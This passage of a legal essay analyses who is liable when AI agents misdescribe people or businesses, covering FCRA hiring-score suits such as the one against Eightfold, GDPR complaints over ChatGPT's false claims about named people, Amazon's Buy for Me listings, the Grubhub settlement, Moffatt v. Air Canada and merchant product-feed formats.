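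TransUnion had also argued that "potential match" was literally true. The majority answered that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. The Court was deciding only who could sue, but its reasoning is a problem for AI providers that hope to avoid liability by hedging. Acme may be just as likely to lose the job if an agent calls it "possibly the company in the fraud suit" as if the agent leaves out "possibly".

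*Fair Credit Reporting Act Update* (2023) describes an advisory opinion in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, concluded that matching by name alone does not meet the Act's accuracy duty. The bureau added that also checking the date of birth does not guarantee that a reporting agency complies. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act itself has not changed. Matching by name alone is harder to excuse in an agent than it was in Name Screen, because an agent can read the whole page and compare the town, the trade and the dates.

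### Reports that nobody understood

Sending a report may not be enough either. RentGrow, which screens tenants for landlords, sent the apartment complex Dorsey Ridge a report that wrongly listed the rental applicant Marco Fernandez as a possible match to a name on the OFAC list. According to JD Supra's *4th Circuit Holds Rental Applicant Lacks Standing to Bring FCRA Claims*, the property manager testified that the application had needed further review because of a criminal record entry. The manager could not remember whether anyone at the complex had looked at the OFAC alert.

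In *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024), the trial judge thought that sending the misleading report was harm enough, but the Fourth Circuit disagreed. The court reasoned that a misleading report harms someone's reputation only if a third party sees it and understands what is defamatory about it, and Fernandez had no evidence that anyone had. The Supreme Court had similarly remarked in a footnote to *Ramirez* that defamation cases generally require evidence that a document was "read and not merely processed".

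An AI agent that screens tenants may only process the report, like the agent that silently drops Wolf River from a shortlist. On a strict reading of *Fernandez*, an applicant it rejected over a false alert would have suffered no harm to his reputation, no matter how many landlords used such an agent.

An applicant whom software rejected because of a false alert could still have a case, since losing an apartment is a concrete harm whether or not a person read the alert. Fernandez lost because he could not connect the alert with any such consequence, and the applicant would have to show that the alert caused the rejection. The FCRA makes this easier than defamation law does, because the landlord must say which agency supplied the report and the agency must disclose the file. Acme has no equivalent way to find out why an agent passed it over.

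Claimants can also try state courts, where the federal limits on standing do not apply. California's appeal courts disagree about whether state law requires a concrete injury. Hinshaw's *Akeela White Analyzes in ARM Compliance Digest* (2024) discusses a ruling that threw out an FCRA suit because the claimant alleged no such injury. Fliegel and Simons (2026), in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, report a later ruling that claimants can bring FCRA suits without one.

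### A German company register and the European right to accuracy

A company in Greenmoss's position has a simpler claim in Germany. In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ruled on a business-information site whose software read official register notices and published the results. The software had matched a notice to the wrong company and reported that that company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automatic and involved no employees, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results.

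The student in Vermont had made nearly the same mistake 48 years earlier. But the German company did not need to prove carelessness or loss to get an order against the site. The Munich judges later reasoned similarly about text that Google's AI had written.

Individuals in Europe can also rely on the GDPR, which covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whereas the FCRA covers only reports for certain purposes. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it obliges the organisation to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 15 lets people see their data and learn where it came from. Article 16 gives them the right to have errors corrected, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

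The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. Fortune (2024) reported that its founder, Max Schrems, was the complainant in the first case. ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong, and OpenAI told him that it could not correct the answer. It could block the date only by also blocking other information about him. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian regulator found it could not decide the case alone. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because the company's European base is in Ireland. The complaint was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

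The second complaint concerns a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In its complaint to the Norwegian regulator, noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle and asked the regulator to order the company to delete the output and adjust the model.

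Holmen would have a poor case in America. He asked the question himself, and there is no evidence that anyone else received the answer, so nobody could testify to having read and believed it. Under the GDPR he does not need such a witness, because the duty of accuracy applies whether or not anyone has seen the data.

What counts as "the data" is less clear when a model makes something up. A credit agency can open a file and change an entry, but ChatGPT has no entry describing Holmen as a murderer. The model generated the sentence from learned patterns and might not generate it again. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement counts as personal data if it appears factual rather than fictional. Holmen should succeed on that test, because nothing in the answer marked it as a story and the true details made it more believable. OpenAI has since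 updated ChatGPT, which now searches the web when asked about people, but noyb objects that the falsehood may remain inside the model.

Deleting something from a trained model is difficult, and blocking every answer that contains a name is a crude substitute. Holmen might welcome such a block, but a self-employed electrician probably would not, because an agent that cannot mention her cannot recommend her. Checking current sources before writing about a named person seems more useful than deletion or blocking, and it is arguably one of the "reasonable steps" that Article 5 already requires.

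No regulator has said so yet. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending 20 months after filing it. The last recorded step was a June 2025 update from the Irish regulator, which had taken over the case. European enforcement against ChatGPT has generally produced very little. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found only one final decision concerning the period of ChatGPT's launch, a €15 million fine that the Italian regulator imposed in 2024, mainly over training data, transparency, a data breach and the protection of minors. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

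Informal pressure has worked better. After the Italian regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that the regulator had spent recent weeks discussing AI agents with global technology companies. Such discussions may improve products, but they do not give Holmen a ruling.

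European courts have been more active on credit scores. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a lender relies heavily on a credit score, the agency that calculated it has itself made an automated decision about the person, which the GDPR restricts. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The same court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. A provider whose agent ranks tenants or job applicants could fall under both rulings if its users accept the ranking without question. These rights would cover the silent rejections that defamation law misses, although they again protect only individuals.

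### When an agent's summary is itself a regulated report

American job applicants are trying to bring AI rankings under the FCRA. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California court in January 2026. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai/careers" and got no interview.

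Eightfold's software gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. According to the complaint by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, a language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job. The software then calculates features such as overlapping skills, the progression of job titles and resemblance to successful employees. A final model combines these features into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software attaches labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

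The substance of the claimants' complaint is that they have never seen what Eightfold told PayPal. They therefore cannot identify any false statements about themselves. If the scores are consumer reports, applicants should have received a separate notice, given permission and had a chance to dispute the contents before PayPal rejected them.

Under the Act, a consumer report must contain information bearing on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Its supplier, a consumer reporting agency, must regularly assemble or evaluate such information for a fee in order to provide reports to others. Someone must also use the information, or expect to use it, to decide whether the individual qualifies for credit, insurance or a job, or for another purpose the Act lists. A score that ranks job applicants plainly meets the purpose requirement, but the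 parties disagree about whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

Eightfold argues that it makes software which employers build into their own systems to analyse the information applicants have given them, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). An employer that sorts applications with a spreadsheet does not turn the spreadsheet's maker into a credit agency. Eightfold also denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

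The claimants cite Eightfold's own privacy policy, which lists LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles, and its patent application, which describes gathering blogs and publications. A patent application shows what a system could do, not necessarily what it did to Kistler, and much of the complaint about her own data rests on "information and belief". But the privacy policy is hard to reconcile with the claim that Eightfold uses only what applicants and employers supply. If Eightfold did add outside material to Kistler's profile, her case is fairly strong. If it scored only her résumé, using patterns learned from other people's careers, she would be asking the court to extend the Act further.

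In 2024 the CFPB took a view close to hers. It advised that a company may count as an agency if it scores people for employers using public data or other employers' data, or if it collects data about people to train a scoring algorithm. The bureau withdrew that advice too in 2025, so the claimants can cite its reasoning but can't present it as the bureau's current position.

The suit is now in federal court, where *Fernandez* could weaken the claimants' case even though it does not bind judges in California. According to the complaint, employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone looks at them. If so, the lower a score is, the less likely it is that a person read it, so the claimants would do better to rely on the lost chance of a job than on harm to their reputations. If the federal judge finds no concrete harm, the case should return to the state courts, whose rulings conflict.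 *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the case as undecided on 1 October, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss was public by early December.

At $100 to $1,000 per willful violation, a class of 100,000 applicants could claim between $10 million and $100 million without proving that any score was wrong.

An agent that researches a job applicant on the open web fits the definition better than Eightfold does in one way, because its purpose is to gather outside information. A recruiter might ask it to look up a candidate and get back a page about court records, old posts and former employers. A service that sells such summaries for hiring would probably be a consumer reporting agency. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had marketed online profiles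 to recruiters without following the Act.

A general assistant is a harder case, since its provider may not know why a user is asking about someone. The provider could forbid use for hiring decisions in its terms, but the FTC warned in 2013 that a company does not escape the Act merely by declaring that it is not a reporting agency. How the provider advertises the assistant and what it knows about its customers should matter more than such terms. LinkedIn won an early ruling in 2015 over a tool that helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues. Mintz (2015) explains that the judge saw the tool as a way to locate people who could give references, not as a basis for the hiring decision. A provider could hardly use that defence if its agent wrote "not recommended" about an applicant.

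Section 230 does not necessarily protect a provider from these claims either. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit let an FCRA suit proceed against a website that bought court records and sold short summaries of them. The plaintiffs alleged that the summaries left out details such as how a charge had ended. The court held that the site could be responsible for the inaccuracy because it had allegedly created the misleading part itself. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an AI summary that leaves out the dismissal of a charge.

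The Act would still not protect Acme Roofing as a company. A self-employed roofer might have a claim, because a report about her business is also a report about her. But American courts have disagreed about whether hiring an independent contractor counts as "employment" under the Act, and a homeowner who wants a new roof is very different from the lenders and employers Congress had in mind.

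## Amazon's Buy for Me: when an agent lists and orders on a wrong description

Amazon's Buy for Me describes a shop's goods and then places the order, whereas a credit agency describes people and leaves its customers to decide what to do. In January 2026, a number of small American shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, had described some of them incorrectly, and was sending the shops orders they had not sought.

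Buy for Me began as a test in April 2025. Amazon said at launch that shoppers who search its app for a product it doesn't sell may see results from other shops in a separate group. Tapping a result opens a product page inside the app, much like the pages for Amazon's own goods. Tapping "Buy for Me" then opens an Amazon checkout page, where the shopper confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method. Amazon's software completes the checkout on the shop's website using the shopper's name, address and card details. The shop delivers the goods and handles returns and complaints. A companion feature, Shop Direct, sends shoppers to the other shop's website to buy for themselves.

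Amazon is the deployer and partly the provider, since the purchasing software uses both its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The shop is the described party. According to GeekWire, Buy for Me covered more than 500,000 products by November 2025, up from 65,000.

### Pants from a stationery shop

Angie Chua founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio and has always avoided selling on Amazon. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that in late December she noticed unusual orders from a buyforme.amazon email address. Many were for goods that had sold out or that she no longer carried. She then found her catalogue on Amazon, where the listing for a vinyl sticker showed a photograph of pants, which she has never sold.

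Chua called the picture "a totally random stock image". Amazon says it doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products, and it is unclear where this one came from. The text is easier to explain, because Amazon tells merchants on its information page that it builds listings from public information on the shop's website but may modify titles and descriptions (quoted by Morton in *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*).

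The orders for discontinued goods are harder to explain. Amazon told GeekWire that its system checks the shop's website to confirm that an item is in stock and the price is correct. If it does, the check failed in Chua's case. But Amazon's agent orders through the shop's own checkout, which presumably should have refused the orders too, so the shop's software may be partly at fault.

Other merchants suffered in ways that had little to do with wrong descriptions. Amanda Stewart's children's clothing shop, Mochi Kids, had 4,000 products on Amazon without her knowledge. The shop also sells goods from independent brands, and one that forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon found its products there. The brand contacted Stewart, who had to convince it that she had not listed them. Sammy Gorin, a New York artist, used Buy for Me to buy one of her own products from the password-protected wholesale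 section of her website, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it uses public information. Orders from that section are exempt from sales tax, and she worried that sales to ordinary shoppers could leave her owing it.

Sarah Burzio, who also sells stationery, told Bloomberg Law (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026) that she didn't worry about the mysterious orders at first because they brought in customers, but those customers then began to complain.

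It is unclear how common the errors were. Chua collected 145 survey responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. Because these brands chose to respond, the survey cannot show what share of listings were wrong.

### Amazon's reply and the change in March

Amazon said that both features were tests, that it had received positive feedback, and that it would promptly remove any business that emailed to opt out, at any time. Chua got her products removed this way, but she says incomplete listings remained, with jumbled titles that could still draw searches away from her site.

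The merchants' main objection was that they should not have had to ask. Amazon said at the launch that brands "have the choice if they want to participate", but a shop that has never heard of the programme can't make that choice.

Amazon is stricter about agents that visit its own store. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that could shop on Amazon for its users, and PPC Land reports that Amazon won a preliminary injunction the following March. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's shopping agent (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Critics called this inconsistent, although Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) also allow agents in until Amazon objects. The difference is that visiting agents must identify themselves with each request, so Amazon knows which ones to refuse, whereas Chua found out about Buy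 for Me from her orders.

On 11 March 2026 Amazon began accepting product feeds, files in which merchants list their own goods, prices and stock. Amanda Doerr, an Amazon vice president, told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that this would save the company having to "source that ourselves through publicly available data on the internet". By November, according to Schock's *Amazon Shop Direct* (2026), merchants could also sign up through a free portal, confirm that they owned their website and connect their catalogue.

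The feeds establish consent only for the shops that supply them, though PPC Land interprets them as basing the programme on consent. When Amazon announced the feeds, it already counted more than 400,000 merchants and 100 million products in Shop Direct, and most of those merchants can't have joined through a system that had just opened. The announcement explained how to opt out but did not promise to remove shops that had never opted in.

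### Grubhub's 325,000 restaurants

Regulators have already dealt with a similar practice at the food delivery company Grubhub. According to the FTC, in 2019 or earlier Grubhub began adding restaurants to its platform without their permission, eventually as many as 325,000, more than half of all those it listed. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said Grubhub often cobbled the listings together from inaccurate sources, with old menus and wrong opening hours.

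The restaurants received orders for food they did not serve. Grubhub's drivers paid with company cards that sometimes failed, so a kitchen could cook a meal and never get paid. Diners blamed the restaurant when the food came late. Restaurants that asked to be removed often got a sales pitch for a paid partnership, and many had to threaten legal action before Grubhub complied.

Grubhub denied the allegations, according to Fortune's *FTC says Grubhub ‘tricked its customers’ and listed restaurants without consent* (2024), but settled with the FTC and Illinois in December 2024. The settlement also covered hidden fees and misleading claims about pay. The judgment was $140 million, but Grubhub had to pay only $25 million because it could not afford the rest. The Illinois Attorney General puts the consumers' share at $24.8 million. The restaurants got no money from this settlement, but Grubhub had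 to take them off its platform at once and may not add others without permission.

The restaurants had to sue to get compensation. The owner of Freshcraft, a beer bar in Denver, sued Grubhub in May 2020, accusing it of steering diners to its partners by telling them that restaurants outside its network were closed or not taking online orders, as reported in MediaPost's *Grubhub Agrees To Settle False-Advertising Claims Involving Non-Partners*. A second group, led by restaurants in North Carolina and California, sued that October over Grubhub's use of their names and logos. The law firm ECJ notes that the settlement proposed in the Freshcraft case offered only changes in Grubhub's conduct. Lawyers for the second group opposed it. In April 2026, five and a half years after the second suit began, a judge approved a $7.1 million settlement with more than 7,000 restaurants, or about $1,000 each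 before legal fees (Wood (2026), in *$7M Grubhub TM Deal Receives Ill. Judge's Final OK*).

California has a simpler rule. Its Fair Food Delivery Act, in force since January 2021, bars delivery platforms from arranging orders from a restaurant without an agreement that expressly authorises them to do so. The ban applies even if the menu is accurate and diners don't think the restaurant is a partner. Chua's business is in California, but the Act covers only food, so it can't help her.

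Amazon's conduct looks milder than Grubhub's. Amazon labels the listings as coming from other shops, charges merchants nothing, and removed Chua's products after an email, whereas Khan accused Grubhub of going out of its way to disguise its involvement. Still, out-of-date listings and orders for things the business no longer offered were central to both disputes, and each business found out from the orders. The Grubhub settlement binds only Grubhub, and no court ruled on whether listing a business without its consent is unlawful in itself.

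### What a merchant could sue for

No merchant appears to have sued Amazon over Buy for Me by early December 2026, though Chua has consulted an intellectual property lawyer. The most promising claim is probably false association, which the second group of restaurants used. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, forbids a business to use a name or symbol in a way likely to confuse people about whether another business is connected with it or has approved what it does. A merchant can bring this claim without having registered its name and without showing that the listing insulted it.

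The restaurants argued that diners assumed every restaurant on Grubhub was a partner, because for years Grubhub had listed only restaurants that had agreed to appear. In August 2024, a federal judge in Illinois accepted that listing unaffiliated restaurants could infringe their trademarks, according to *Grubhub’s listing of unaffiliated restaurants on its platform could infringe TM* (2024). Shoppers may likewise assume that every merchant on Amazon chose to sell there, since sellers normally sign up. Several merchants told Modern Retail that the Buy for Me listings looked like ordinary Amazon product pages.

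Amazon would argue that its labels prevent confusion, as it did successfully in *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015), a case brought by a watchmaker that did not sell on Amazon. A search for the company's watches produced other brands, but a federal appeals court held that shoppers were unlikely to be confused because Amazon had clearly labelled each watch with its maker's name. Amazon can also hardly offer to buy a Bobo sticker without using the name "Bobo", and trademark law lets a business use somebody else's name to refer to that person's genuine goods, provided it does not suggest an endorsement.

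Stewart has good evidence against that defence. The brand that contacted her knew the trade, yet when it saw its goods on Amazon, it wondered whether Mochi Kids had listed them. The pants also count against Amazon, because a listing that attaches a shop's name to something it has never sold does not refer to genuine goods. But one absurd photograph may be too obvious a mistake to mislead anyone.

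The same statute covers false advertising about another company's goods, as in the Freshcraft suit. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a business does not have to compete directly with the advertiser to bring this claim, as long as the deception damages its sales or reputation. An American merchant would therefore not face the problem the perfume company had in Berlin, where its unfair competition claim failed because Google does not sell perfume. The merchant would still have to show that the false detail mattered to buyers and that the listing counts as advertising.

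State unfair competition laws are broader but often provide smaller awards. California's law lets a business sue only if it has lost money or property, and the main remedies are an injunction and the return of what the defendant took. Chua cancelled orders and issued refunds, so she may have lost enough to sue, but Amazon took no fee from her that it could return. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair methods of competition, and its commissioners disagreed over that theory in Grubhub. Gordon and McKennie report that Commissioner Andrew Ferguson saw no facts in the complaint showing that the listings had affected competition in meal delivery.

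Trade libel fits these facts worst. The merchant must show a false statement that puts customers off, actual malice, and lost sales, which were already hard for Wolf River Electric to prove. A statement that a restaurant is closed could qualify. In the English case *Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892), an engineer recovered damages from a newspaper that had wrongly reported that his firm no longer existed. But most of the errors the merchants described in Buy for Me listings made the shop look better than it was, by showing more in stock than it had. Customers don't avoid a shop for that reason, though they become angry later when the order is cancelled.

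### One order with the wrong return policy

A false return policy works the same way. Suppose a shop sells a child's raincoat for $90 and marks it "final sale, no returns", but Amazon's listing says "free returns within 30 days". A shopper taps "Buy for Me", the coat is too small, and the shop refuses to take it back. Something like this may already have happened. One anonymous merchant quoted by Morton described a Buy for Me customer who complained about the lack of free return labels, though the customer may have assumed that Amazon's usual terms applied.

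The question would rarely come up in Europe, because consumers there can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. American law has no such general right, so the answer depends on whose promise "free returns" was.

The law of agency determines when one person's words or acts bind another. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, what someone says for a business binds it in two main situations. The speaker has actual authority if the business has led the speaker to believe that it wants the statement made, and apparent authority if the business has given the customer reason to believe that the speaker may speak for it. A speaker can't create either kind merely by claiming to have it.

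The raincoat shop never asked Amazon to describe its goods and never told shoppers to rely on Amazon's description. A business can also approve an unauthorised promise after the fact, which lawyers call ratification, but only if it knows what was promised. Stewart fulfilled some Buy for Me orders before she realised where they came from, so she cannot have approved what Amazon had told those customers. The position would be less clear if a shop had joined the programme, seen the false policy on its listing and kept accepting orders.

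The shopper is in a weaker position. Amazon acted at the shopper's request, and its launch announcement said that the customer is "in control of the AI agent acting on their behalf". If Amazon is the shopper's agent, the purchase binds the shopper. The law also normally treats people as knowing what their agents learn in the course of the job. If a human assistant saw "final sale" at the checkout and forgot to mention it, the buyer would still be bound by those words. The same rule would treat a Buy for Me shopper as having known the true policy, even though the listing showed the opposite.

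It is unclear whether a court would go that far when nobody at Amazon read the words either. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it and says it cannot be an agent. Amazon as a company can be an agent, but a judge might hesitate to say that the company "learned" something its software only processed while placing an order.

Agency law also requires agents to take reasonable care on behalf of the people they act for, so a human purchasing agent who carelessly got the return policy wrong would normally have to compensate the shopper for the loss. The shopper's claim is therefore against Amazon, not the shop, unless the shopper has agreed to give it up.

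### Why the electronic agent rules do not settle it

American legislatures wrote rules for contracts made by software more than 25 years ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents helped make it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person bound.

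These rules establish that the shopper and the shop have a contract, but they don't cover the return policy. Their drafters had in mind programs such as a retailer's stock system, which orders more paper from a supplier's system when supplies run low. Such a program carries out a decision the retailer has already made. An AI shopping agent also supplies the information its user relies on to decide, and the Act has no rule for when that information is wrong.

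The closest provision is section 10, on mistakes. It lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent offered no chance to correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. This helps someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. In the raincoat purchase, Amazon's software made the error, not the buyer, and Amazon's confirmation page would not have revealed it.

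Ordinary contract law offers a little more help. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a buyer misled by someone outside the contract can usually cancel, unless the seller acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the falsehood, and has already given something of value or relied on the deal. So the shopper could probably cancel before the shop had packed the coat, but not after it arrived. A shop that had already received several complaints about "free returns" from buyforme.amazon addresses would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to know.

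Many shoppers would instead dispute the charge with their bank. The shop can answer that it disclosed its return policy at the checkout, but the shopper never saw that page. If the bank sides with the shopper, the shop loses the $90, and perhaps the coat as well. Another of Morton's anonymous merchants claimed that 28% of its Amazon-related orders had ended in such chargebacks, though that was only three or four of a dozen or so orders. Chargebacks can therefore shift the loss to a merchant who owes the buyer nothing under contract law.

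### Air Canada's chatbot

A similar error ended better for a Canadian passenger. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund, and Air Canada refused.

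In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Moffatt received C$812, including interest and fees.

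In Moffatt, Air Canada deployed the chatbot, was the company it described, and sold the ticket, so no one else could be responsible. In the raincoat case, Amazon wrote the description and the shop made the sale. Moffatt's reasoning would make Amazon responsible, because the false policy was on Amazon's page, and gives no ground for holding the shop to a promise it never made. A shop whose own chatbot falsely promised free returns would be responsible, as Air Canada was.

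The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. Amazon could also cite its contract terms, which are long and easy to find, whereas Air Canada referred to its terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part.

### What Amazon's terms can and cannot do

Amazon's Conditions of Use (30 May 2025 version) put nearly all of this risk on the shopper. Amazon does not guarantee that product descriptions are accurate, complete or current. People who buy from other businesses through its services buy "directly from those third parties, not from Amazon", and Amazon accepts no responsibility for those businesses' actions, products or content. A general clause also excludes Amazon's liability for any information on its services, as far as the law allows.

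The clause on other businesses doesn't fit the raincoat case well, because it disclaims responsibility for what the shop says, and the shop told the truth. Amazon would have to rely on the general exclusion, which seems to cover Amazon's own mistakes. State consumer protection laws may limit that exclusion, particularly if Amazon knew that its listings often misstated return policies. But a shopper who could resell the $90 coat for $50 has lost $40, and the terms require disputes to go to courts in King County, Washington. Few people would sue there over $40, so Amazon is unlikely to pay even if the exclusion is invalid.

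None of this binds a merchant who never agreed to it. Amazon and the shopper can divide the risk between themselves, but their contract can't make the merchant accept returns or take away its claim for false association. Silence is not normally consent either, so a merchant doesn't accept anything merely by failing to send an opt-out email. Amazon might have a better argument against a merchant who knows about the programme, keeps taking the orders and benefits from the sales.

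Many shop owners also buy things on Amazon, and the conditions apply to everyone who does. If Chua has ever ordered anything there, Amazon could try to hold her to the King County clause. That should fail in a dispute about her catalogue, because the clause covers claims relating to "your use of any Amazon Service", and her complaint is about Amazon's use of her shop.

The shop's own terms may matter more, because Amazon's agent completes the purchase on the shop's website. If the checkout clearly presents the return policy and requires acceptance, the shop can argue that Amazon accepted it on the shopper's behalf. Shopify, whose software runs many of the affected shops, has also added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites, in a file that only machines read. This notice is a weaker basis for a contract than a box the agent has to tick, but it would make it harder for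 Amazon to say that it did not know the shop objected.

A merchant that signs up for the new portal gives up part of this protection. It has agreed to let Amazon show its goods, which undermines a claim for false association, and it may have given Amazon authority to describe them. Amazon's general conditions already require people who post content to promise that it is accurate and to cover claims resulting from it. If the portal's terms contain a similar promise, the merchant would be responsible for errors in its own file, but responsibility for errors Amazon introduced when rewriting the file would still be open to dispute.

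## Product feeds and agent cards: letting merchants describe themselves

If the raincoat shop had published its return policy in a form that software can read, and Amazon had repeated it, there would have been no promise of free returns to dispute. OpenAI, Google and others now want merchants to publish such self-declarations so that agents don't have to piece together a description from web pages. When an agent bases its answer on a self-declaration, the party being described is also the source, which makes some errors less likely and others easier to trace.

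### Five formats

The oldest format still in wide use is schema.org markup, a vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced in 2011. A merchant adds labels to the code of its pages so that software can tell that "90.00" is a price in dollars. The labels can also give the merchant's address and opening hours. Visitors normally don't see the labels.

Merchants can send product feeds to OpenAI as well as to Amazon. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 for purchases through ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Product feed schema* sets out how merchants describe their goods. Each row of the feed covers one item, such as a coat in one size and colour. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products using structured data from merchants and other companies, along with what the model generates before it searches. Shops on Shopify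 don't have to do anything, because ChatGPT already receives their data.

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), released in January 2026, lets an agent query a shop directly. The shop publishes a profile at a fixed location on its website, listing the services it supports and where to send requests. The specification, UCP (2026), does not require a central registry to approve the profile. Google still chooses which merchants can sell through its own AI products. Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* describes a gradual US rollout that gives selected merchants a checkout button in AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot.

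Google also introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025, for agents that work with one another. Whoever runs an agent writes an agent card for it. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include a name, a description, a list of skills and the technical details for reaching the agent, but it need not name the company behind the agent. Google Cloud documents such cards for its own agents. Acme Roofing could use one to state that its booking agent schedules roof inspections, but the card has no dedicated field for Acme's prices or licence.

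Agents make the least use of llms.txt, a short text file that summarizes a website for language models and links to its main pages. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in 2024. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28% of the domains it examined published the file, but that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. PPC Land reports that programs that fetch pages to answer users' questions made only 1.1% of the requests. The 28% is an upper bound for the web as a whole, because Ahrefs' customers know more about search marketing than most website owners. Common Crawl, which archives the web, cites an estimate that under 0.005% of all websites publish the file. A shop that states its return policy in llms.txt is therefore unlikely to change what agents tell shoppers.

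### One raincoat in a feed

OpenAI's feed requires nine product fields, including the price, the stock status and the seller's name. Returns, ratings and barcode numbers are optional. The raincoat shop, called Puddle Lane here, might enter the following.

| Field | Puddle Lane's entry | Error it helps prevent | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 90.00 USD | Invention | Outdated data, if the price rises before the next update |
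| Availability | In stock | Invention | Outdated data, once the last coat has sold |
| Accepts returns | False | Invention, such as "free returns" | Distortion, if the AI rewrites the policy |
| Seller name and page | Puddle Lane, with a link to its shop | Mixed identity between shops | A false source, if an impostor enters the same name |
| Barcode number | 14 digits | Mixed identity between products | Mixed identity, if the shop enters another coat's number |
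| Description | "Waterproof, for ages 4 to 5" | Invention | A false source, if the coat leaks |
| Rating and number of reviews | 4.80 from 254 reviews | Invention | A false source, if the shop made up the figures |

The return fields would have helped the raincoat shopper most. One states whether the shop accepts returns, another gives the number of days allowed, and a third links to the policy. If Puddle Lane supplies only the link, OpenAI treats the first field as unspecified, even if the linked page is headed "final sale", and the AI may again have to interpret a web page.

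Leaving a field blank can create an error. OpenAI warns merchants that it may treat an item as new if they don't state its condition, so ChatGPT could present a second-hand coat as new even though nobody had said it was.

The barcode number ends in a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other digits. Checking it catches any single mistyped digit, but not a valid number that belongs to a different coat.

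ChatGPT can distort even correct entries, because it doesn't necessarily show them as the merchant wrote them. OpenAI tells shoppers that ChatGPT may write its own simplified titles and descriptions, and that labels such as "Budget-friendly" are not verified statements. It also advises them to confirm the return policy with the merchant. Still, the feed makes a distortion much easier to catch, because a program can check "free returns within 30 days" against a field that contains "false" more reliably than against a page of legal terms.

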